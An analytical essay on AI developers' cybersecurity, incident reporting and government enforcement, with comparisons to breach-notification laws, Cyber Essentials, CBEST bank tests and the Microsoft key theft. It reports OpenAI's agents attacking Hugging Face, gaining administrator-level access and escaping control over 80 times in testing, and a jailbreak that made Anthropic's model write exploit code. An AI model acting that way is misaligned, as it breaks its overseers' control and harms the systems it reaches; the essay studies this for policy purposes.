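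Her argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If they are years behind, the research creates something new to steal, and a pause could give defenders time to replace the old encryption. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has good evidence on how close foreign laboratories are, and the agencies may not know either. Restricting the findings while letting the work continue seems a sensible compromise if the restrictions hold, but the public has only the companies' word that they will.

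### Private notice and public notice

Private notice gives officials time to check a discovery and plan a response before attackers hear of it. Meanwhile, everyone else keeps relying on a system that a few people know is weak. The NSA breaks foreign codes, so if it receives the notice, it might not want the weakness fixed quickly.

How long officials can delay a warning depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose organisations need 18 months to replace their encryption after a public warning, and a foreign intelligence service would find the same weakness on its own in two years. Officials can then keep quiet for at most six months. If a spy steals the method in the third month, organisations can't replace their encryption in time, even if officials warn them immediately.

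The government waited until 2 December, several months after the first private notices, to urge a faster move to newer encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had expected it to take even longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, which suggests that a clear warning can speed up this work considerably.

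The public warning, however, was unclear. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly contradictory messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. The NSA called for immediate action on the same day that it and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on newer forms of encryption, which many people confused with the secret findings. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and an official had to tell reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

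Most of this confusion was avoidable. The people issuing a warning can say which systems are affected, how urgent the repair is and what to install, without explaining how the attack works. The joint statement included some of this information, but it came three days late.

The case for prompt public notice is stronger for breaches, because there is usually less information that needs to stay secret. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had announced one. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to an office in Sacramento, the three organisations that Claude had broken into might still not know. Victims should be told first, and the technical details can wait until the weakness is fixed, but a short public account rarely needs to wait for the full investigation.

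### Why companies under-report

Companies often have no duty to report, and they may be tempted to read an unclear definition in the way that requires less. A report can also attract lawsuits, worry customers and give an investigator evidence that the company broke its own published promises. Since outsiders may never discover a theft of model weights, staying silent can seem better for the company, especially to executives who have persuaded themselves that no customer was affected.

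Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage, because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that say little. They also warn against tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, because a company could then assess its risks less thoroughly to avoid finding problems it would have to report.

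They suggest several ways to make reporting easier. During an emergency, a company could send a simple notice and add details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and officials could let companies combine or anonymise some reports. Agencies would have to protect trade secrets but should pass the information to those who can use it. A state office with no power over national security can do little with a report of foreign espionage, yet some state laws restrict such offices from sharing what companies tell them about their internal use of models.

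The cryptography episode gives companies another reason to stay silent. Those that came forward early reportedly came under pressure to stop the research. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly. A developer with a promising but alarming result may therefore wonder whether to mention it before finishing the work. Officials could ease that worry by stating in advance what they may ask of a company that reports a discovery, how long a pause could last and who would review it.

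## Enforcing requirements while keeping companies cooperative

When a company tells officials about a security weakness, it also gives them grounds to act against the company. Governments need some way to make careless companies improve, but the more a company fears punishment, the less information it will volunteer.

### What officials can do

When a company's security falls short, a government usually has some of these tools:

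- Correction plans: the company agrees to make repairs by set dates, and officials check them.
- Fines: the company pays for a breach of the rules or for lying about one.
- Loss of contracts: agencies stop buying from the company.
- Publicity: officials name the company and describe what it did wrong.
- Orders: officials or a court tell the company to do something or to stop, for example by withdrawing a model.

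A correction plan makes sense as the first response to most security failures because it deals with the fault itself. A fine might arrive years later, and publicizing a weakness before the company has fixed it helps attackers. But a company has little reason to keep to a plan unless it expects a harsher response for breaking it. Orders work fastest, but they also do the most damage if officials have misjudged the danger.

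### Penalties in California, New York and Europe

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
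| False statements | Same maximum | Same maximum | Same maximum, for misleading answers to official requests |
| Weak security alone | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty possible |
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

A large developer can be liable under California's SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same list. It also lets the state's new AI office charge a developer $1,000 a day for not filing its disclosure statement or for leaving false information in it.

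Either state can therefore punish bad security mainly when it contradicts something the company wrote. A developer could owe $1 million if thieves got in because it had skipped a control it promised in its framework, but it might owe nothing if the control was never in the framework. The European Commission can fine a developer for inadequate cybersecurity regardless of what the developer has promised.

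Legislators in both states reduced the penalties before finishing their laws. California's had been $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while the European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The state penalties could add up, but neither law explains how to count violations, so a server left unprotected for 100 days might count as one violation or 100.

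The European process also gives a developer more chances to correct problems. The Commission can ask the developer to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can accept binding commitments instead of taking further action. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

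Enforcement depends on someone finding the violation. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report a violation to the attorney general, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A database engineer who came across a stray copy of the model weights would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

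### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026 no developer was publicly known to have paid a penalty under California's SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for frontier models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In September the group said that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

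The February dispute shows how vague wording in a framework can protect the company that wrote it.

California's largest case, over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, relies on laws older than SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026)). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Attorneys general from several states also jointly demanded answers, saying OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

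In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems, which would be a serious failure of the company's security. No court has tested these claims yet.

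The suit may lead other developers' lawyers to conclude that it is safer to tell officials as little as possible. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that number is now in a public lawsuit against the company. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that account is right, OpenAI was already saying little before it was sued, so officials had little to gain by not suing.

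### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The most forceful federal action so far came ten days after Executive Order 14409, which had disclaimed any licensing of AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it for defence.

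At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

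The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

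Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that no tester had found a method that defeated Fable's safeguards broadly. It also said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

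The government has not published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such "is-informed" letters to stop chip makers supplying particular Chinese customers, but this order covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

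Some people suspected a different motive, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No public evidence proves this, and Commerce could have answered the suspicion by explaining the threat and what would resolve it. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the directive as the licensing regime that the administration had said it wasn't creating.

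Senator Jim Banks, who sits on a committee that oversees export controls, had written to officials that month to ask how the United States could keep China and others from stealing model weights. The directive did not address theft, so his letter is weak evidence of support for what Commerce did. By early December Congress had not passed a law creating the kind of process Anthropic wanted, although a Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models.

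### How access returned

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials during the talks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than a hundred American companies and federal agencies could then use it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

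By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks it more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. In Anthropic's tests, every model it tried, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government shut down a product over a weakness that its own testing centre did not consider alarming.

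The directive concerned what customers could make the model do. Nobody had stolen the weights or broken into Anthropic's network, and the new classifier did not make either harder. Only the ban on foreign employees resembles a measure against insider threats, and it would also have locked out some of the people who maintain the model's defences.

Even so, the episode may make companies less willing to tell the government about their own security. Anthropic had let American officials attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and it still lost the product three days after releasing it. A penetration test of a large network nearly always finds weaknesses, and an executive who remembers what happened in June may not want to give the results to an agency that could overreact.

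Staying silent would not have protected Anthropic, however, because another company found the flaw. Anthropic's record of tests with CAISI may even have helped it, since officials could check its claims quickly. Developers might reasonably keep sharing findings and explain how serious each one is and how they are fixing it.

Anthropic promised to share more with officials, including earlier access to important models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It was trying to keep its products on the market at the time, so these promises are weak evidence of how open a company would be without that pressure. OpenAI was also affected, and in late June it agreed, at the administration's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved.

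### Contracts as pressure

The administration can apply pressure more quietly through federal purchasing. Section 3(b) of Memorandum 11, which the White House issued a week before the directive, tells the heads of defence, intelligence and other agencies with national security systems to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The instruction applies as far as the law permits and also covers subcontractors.

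Agencies can end a contract "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which needs no fault. They can also grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Threat intelligence sharing is a permitted reason for a waiver, so an agency could keep exchanging warnings with a company while cancelling its other business with it.

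The policies that a company must not defy are mostly about the government's control of what it buys, such as the rule against disabling a system without approval. Poor cybersecurity could also violate these policies, since the memorandum calls for AI systems to be reliable and keep information confidential, but the termination clause does not specifically mention it. Breaking Defense read the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic, with room for a waiver because the NSA was using Mythos.

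The law firm Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* points out that the clause turns broad policy language into a serious contracting remedy. A legal analysis on Mondaq expects agencies to translate the policies into contract terms. Until they do, suppliers have to guess what counts as a "pattern". The memorandum also tells agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". That instruction is addressed to officials, so a company that declined a voluntary model review would probably not be violating it, though a company with a large defence contract may not want to take the risk.

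The clause can affect even developers with no federal contracts. Such a developer might sell its model to a software firm that has them, and the firm would want to know whether its supplier was likely to cause trouble. Federal contracts can also weaken state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

Pressure of this kind gets companies to take part, but a company cooperating to protect its contracts will tend to provide little more than officials ask for. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, as seems likely, other developers have good reason to doubt how voluntary the next request will be.

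### Why candour and penalties conflict

SB 53 relies on companies to produce evidence about their risks, and officials can then check that evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as the law's central idea. This approach works badly if honest companies do worse than secretive ones.

Suppose a large developer discovers that it has broken a security promise in its framework, and thinks officials have a one-in-ten chance of finding out on their own. If it confesses, it could owe $1 million. If it publicly claims to be in compliance and officials catch it, it could owe $2 million, because the false statement is a second violation. Counting only penalties, lying would therefore cost it $200,000 on average, $800,000 less than confessing.

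Larger fines don't encourage companies to report their own problems if the fines rise equally for those that confess and those that don't. A regulator has to catch more of the companies that hide problems, punish concealment much more heavily, or go easier on companies that come forward. Most executives will worry more about orders to take a product offline than about fines. A company whose product earned $10 million a day would lose $180 million if the product were offline for 18 days, about as long as Fable was.

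Without any penalties, companies could easily weaken a voluntary promise when a deadline approaches. Anthropic publicly narrowed its promise about insider threats in 2025, but a company that had never published such a promise could have dropped it without anyone noticing.

### Making it safer to be honest

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some penalties if it promptly reports a problem and fixes it. In the example above, cutting the fine for a company that reports promptly to below $200,000 would make reporting cheaper than staying silent. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying conduct, so that officials can still use evidence they find elsewhere. It should also exclude deliberate violations and repeated failures to fix the same fault, or a company could report the same weakness every quarter and never repair it.

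The state laws offer only part of this. They keep incident reports out of public records, but New York's office must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue. A state safe harbour also couldn't bind the Commerce Department. The agencies that can shut down a product would have to join in, and they seem unlikely to give up that power in an emergency. They could more realistically promise not to use a company's report as the sole basis for an order unless the danger was immediate.

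Another remedy is to separate testing from enforcement. Britain's AI Security Institute has no powers over developers, which probably makes it easier for them to show it unfinished safeguards. CAISI can't fine anyone either, but it belongs to the department that sent the June directive. Separate offices won't reassure companies without a written rule on which findings the offices can share with each other. Testers would still need to raise the alarm if they found, say, that anyone on the internet could download a dangerous model's weights. A narrow exception for such cases seems worth losing some trust.

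Published criteria would help companies predict how officials will respond. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes rating a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. Companies that write the scale have an interest in low scores, so officials should set the final version and have outside experts test it. A similar scale for company security could rate a weakness by whether an intruder could reach the weights, how long the weakness had existed, whether anyone had used it, and how soon the company could close it.

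Appeals matter most for orders, because a company can contest a fine before paying it but may have to obey an order immediately. American law gives companies little help in appealing orders, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, which is easier for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars than for one with 150 employees. Officials can't wait for a hearing before issuing an emergency order, but the order could expire after two weeks unless they gave the company written reasons and an independent panel with security clearances agreed to extend it.

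Published criteria and time limits seem the easiest of these to adopt, because they cost little and leave officials free to act in a real emergency. A safe harbour could do more to encourage companies to be candid, but only if they believe the government will honour it. After the events of June, a policy statement may not be enough to convince them.

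## Whether such engagement improved security in other industries

Governments have set and enforced security rules in older industries for decades, but AI policymakers still lack a clear record of what works. Mitch and colleagues could not firmly conclude which of these older regimes gives the best security, because so little information is public about how well companies' defences perform.

Most of the research measures whether companies complied with the rules. Compliance is easier to measure than the number of successful attacks, but a hospital could buy every security tool on a checklist and still have its patients' records stolen after a clerk opens a malicious email. Researchers have tried to measure the harm itself in only a few studies. The best known concern American breach-notification laws and a British security certificate.

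### Breach-notification laws

In the 2000s, American states began to pass laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen or lost. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), these laws are supposed to make companies protect data better, for fear of lawsuits and losing customers, and to let people who receive a notice take precautions.

US states passed data breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without a law over time. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison using identity-theft figures from the Federal Trade Commission, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the research, which covered 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of only 2 per cent, according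 to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

The true effect could be larger than either estimate. A company with customers in all fifty states will probably protect their data the same way everywhere, so a law in one state may also prevent thefts in states that have none, and a comparison between states would miss this. The laws may also have led more people to notice and report identity theft, which would hide part of any decrease. But a fall in identity theft doesn't prove that companies became more secure, because some customers may have cancelled their cards sooner.

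The laws also differ a good deal. Some require a notice to a regulator as well as to customers, some let customers sue, and they differ on how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research by Aniket Kesari, who argued that legal scholars had overlooked these differences. An average across all the states could hide a few laws that work well. *Sound and Fury* described the question in 2024 as "far from settled".

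In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, adopted a rule meant to inform investors. It required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The early filings showed more about how companies report incidents than about how secure they are. Many companies used the heading created for material incidents to report ones they had not judged material, so in May 2024 an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked them to report those under a different heading.

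It would be hard to tell from filings whether the rule made companies more secure. A rise in reports could result from worse security, better detection or more cautious lawyers. Researchers can also measure how a company's share price reacts to a report, but that reaction reflects what investors expect the breach to cost the company and leaves out most of the harm to everyone else.

### Cyber Essentials in Britain

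Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. The government requires a certificate for some of its contracts.

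Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government, brings together much of the evidence. It cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's five protections dealt with 99 per cent of vulnerabilities exploitable over the internet, compared with none when the protections were absent. This is good evidence that the protections work once an organisation has them, but it does not show whether the certificate leads more organisations to adopt them.

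Insurance records come closer to measuring real harm. Among organisations with the same cyber insurance policy, those with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than those without. In a speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister gave a newer figure of 92 per cent and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

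The figures don't prove that certification reduces claims, because careful organisations are probably more likely to apply for a certificate. Suppose that each year 2 in 100 careful organisations make a claim, compared with 10 in 100 careless ones. If all the careful organisations were certified and none of the careless ones were, certified organisations would make 80 per cent fewer claims even if certification had no effect.

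Certified organisations are unusual. About 31,000 held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those in Pye Tait Consulting's survey thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections anyway. But 35 per cent said they had first applied mainly because government contracts required it, so not all of them were especially keen on security.

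The survey covered 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the holders, 91 per cent said the scheme had made them more confident of being safe from a common attack. The uncertified organisations were about as confident, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. Members' confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether a security scheme works.

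Evidence about suppliers is also mixed. Only 8 per cent of the certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, while 57 per cent found it too difficult to tell. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports that incidents fell by about 80 per cent after a wealth management company asked more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, but this is a promotional case study with no comparison group.

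The scheme probably reduces common attacks, though by less than the minister's figure suggests. It is not designed to stop advanced, targeted attacks.

### The power grid before and after 2005

In 1965 a blackout left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. The electricity industry responded with voluntary reliability standards. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

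The new law clearly gave the standards more force, but it is much less clear whether it made the grid harder to hack. Counting blackouts would not settle this, because storms and equipment failures cause them too. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the standards still did not fully cover the practices NIST recommended.

The most useful evidence from the electricity industry is that it came to favor mandatory standards. Utilities share electricity, so one company's neglect can cut off another's customers. After decades of voluntary standards that some utilities did not fully follow, the body that ran the standards asked Congress for the power to compel compliance.

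### Defence contractors and health records

The Pentagon at first let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019, its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use the required protections. Some systems lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Contractors also handled known vulnerabilities badly and protected sensitive government information poorly. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win certain contracts.

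American health regulators had a similar experience. In the early years of the patient data rules, they relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments and rarely audited them without a complaint or breach. When they began auditing a sample on their own initiative, they found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

These audits measured compliance, not how many thefts the missing protections allowed, but they are still strong evidence against relying on attestation alone. Not all of the organisations were dishonest. Mitch and colleagues note that small health care providers struggled to complete the required risk assessments because they lacked expertise and found the rules complicated.

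### Payment-card certificates

An outside check can also give false comfort. Online shops that accept payment cards have to pass a remote security scan every three months. They choose and pay for the scanning service themselves, as companies usually do with auditors.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a realistic online shop with 35 security flaws. A remote scan should have been able to find 29 of them, including 26 serious enough that the shop had to fix them to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six commercial services, fixed only what each service required, and had the shop scanned again to get it certified.

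| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the card industry | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Some found serious problems and issued a certificate anyway. Even the best one missed two login pages that would let an attacker send commands to the shop's database, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Scanner 4 had the same results as scanner 1 at about a sixth of the price, because it uses scanner 1's technology.

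The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They could look only for flaws that were visible from outside without disrupting the site. They did not study the on-site audits that the largest merchants undergo, which might be better, or measure whether the flawed sites suffered more thefts. But in 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, although it was officially compliant.

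Certified hardware has had similar problems. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson demonstrated cheap, practical attacks on two certified and widely used card terminals, the devices on which customers type their PINs. They judged both the terminals and the certification process unsatisfactory.

### Regulators that could not keep up

Even good checks depend on having enough staff to do them. The American health-data rules cover more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. At one point there were only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow, since they covered only 8 of 180 requirements.

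The department also publishes a list of breaches affecting more than 500 people, widely known as the "wall of shame". The rise in breaches suggests that this publicity could not make up for the lack of inspectors. It doesn't prove that the publicity failed, because hospitals were moving their records onto computers at the same time.

FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use, was meant to keep insecure products out. It could not process applications fast enough, so some agencies used unapproved services instead of waiting.

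The rules for chemical plants declined more slowly. They set 18 security objectives and let each plant decide how to meet them, which should have made it easier to adapt to new threats. But GAO reported in 2020 that officials had not reviewed or updated the cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. After the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023, plants could keep their security measures, but nobody had the power to inspect them.

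These examples show regulators failing for want of staff, upkeep or legal authority. They do not show that the original rules were wrong.

### Attack tests on British banks

British financial regulators go further than most in testing whether defences work. Under the CBEST programme, which began in 2014, professional testers imitate real attackers and try to break into the live systems of banks, insurers and other important financial firms. American regulators generally encourage discussion exercises instead, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

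The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these tests. The testers most often imitated foreign states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one computer to another, so 469 is not the number of break-ins.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not installed security updates. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or on shared drives, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was asking for help. Poorly tuned monitoring systems missed the early stages of attacks. Yet when the firms assessed how well they collected and used threat intelligence, they scored above their targets in every category.

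The previous year's tests had also found gaps in basic defences, according to FIN. Outsiders cannot judge from the published reports whether a decade of testing has improved security, because the reports do not name the firms, so nobody outside can tell whether a firm that did badly in one test did better in the next. Skilled testers will also nearly always find something, so repeated findings do not prove that the testing has achieved little. To measure progress, the regulators would have to send equally good testers back to the same firm and compare how long they took to get in and how quickly the defenders noticed.

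The CBEST tests found weaknesses that real attackers could use, which a questionnaire might have missed. The regulators expect firms to fix these weaknesses, assign responsibility and deadlines for the repairs, and check that the repairs reduce the risk. They also encourage firms to hire different testers each time, so that weaknesses that one team misses do not go unnoticed for years. CBEST is good evidence that attack tests can reveal problems, but the public results do not show how much safer the banks have become.

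### The review of Microsoft

One case from outside AI is Microsoft's loss of a cryptographic key to state hackers linked to China. Microsoft used the key to confirm people's identities, so the hackers could forge login credentials with it. In May and June 2023, they got into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

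The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts with no power to punish anyone, investigated the attack. Microsoft cooperated fully, and the board interviewed 20 organisations, including other leading cloud companies. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

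The board found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid two years later. The company had stopped replacing keys by hand after a large outage and had neither an automatic replacement system nor an alarm for old keys. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a detailed activity log that was available only to customers who paid extra.

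The review also made Microsoft correct a misleading public account. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation, and told the board in November that the account was inaccurate. But it did not publish a correction until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Until then, customers were judging their own risks using the wrong explanation.

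The board found problems with warnings to victims, too. Some victims mistook the emailed notices for spam and ignored them. One congressman thought a message from Microsoft looked fraudulent, and learned only later from the FBI that hackers had got into his personal email. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it could identify. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing with AI companies in advance on how staff will recognise a genuine warning.

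### What Microsoft changed

Some of Microsoft's later changes closely match the board's criticisms. The company now automatically replaces its signing keys and keeps them in special hardware, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By April 2025 it had also moved the signing service for consumer accounts to a more isolated computing environment, and 92 per cent of employees' main work accounts used a phishing-resistant sign-in method (Microsoft). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that November, reports a figure of 99.6 per cent for employees and devices, and says the company was detecting and fixing 99.5 per cent of the live passwords and keys left in its code.

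The board does not deserve all the credit for Microsoft's security improvements. Microsoft launched its security programme in November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. That was after the investigation had begun but several months before the board's report. The theft had also embarrassed Microsoft in front of the American government, a very important customer, so the company would have had to respond in any case.

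The figures come from Microsoft and describe its protections, not how often attackers still get through. In January 2024, early in the programme, the company disclosed that Russian state hackers had accessed sensitive corporate email accounts, and it later found that they had also accessed some of its source code. But Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with a "significant effort" to improve its foundations, and as a former member of that review board he had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

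The review probably helped. The clearest evidence is the correction, which Microsoft published a week after telling the board it would. The automatic replacement of keys is weaker evidence, since the company might have introduced it anyway. The detailed public report also gave customers a list of faults to ask about.

### The end of the board

On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. In its memo, the department wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

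One dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to learn to run an investigation. Moussouris, a former member, expected that any replacements would have to start from scratch (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). In May the Office of Senator Warner (2025) complained that the public would not get a full account of the telephone hacks.

The board could investigate a powerful company but not fine it, and it had little protection against being shut down. Companies have less reason to act on a review body's findings if it can be shut down in the middle of an investigation, because it may not be able to follow up.

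### What carries over to AI developers

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to inspect than health care does. If the rules covered 15 developers, a regulator with 60 inspectors could assign four to each. That would allow detailed audits and repeated attack tests, so the regulator would not need to rely on automated scans. It would still have to recruit people who understand AI infrastructure.

The small number of AI companies makes it harder to measure success, however. Insurance claims and consumer complaints can reveal patterns among thousands of organisations, but not among ten. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of losing model weights in a given year, and a new rule halves that chance. The chance of four years without a theft would be about 13 per cent without the rule and 36 per cent with it. Four years without a known theft would therefore be only modest evidence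 that the rule worked, especially as some thefts might have gone unnoticed.

Regulators would have to measure defences more directly. CBEST is the best model for this because its testers imitate capable attackers on live systems. Such tests would also allow fair comparisons over time if testers returned to the same company with similar resources. A company's systems may change a lot between tests, which is a reason to test more often.

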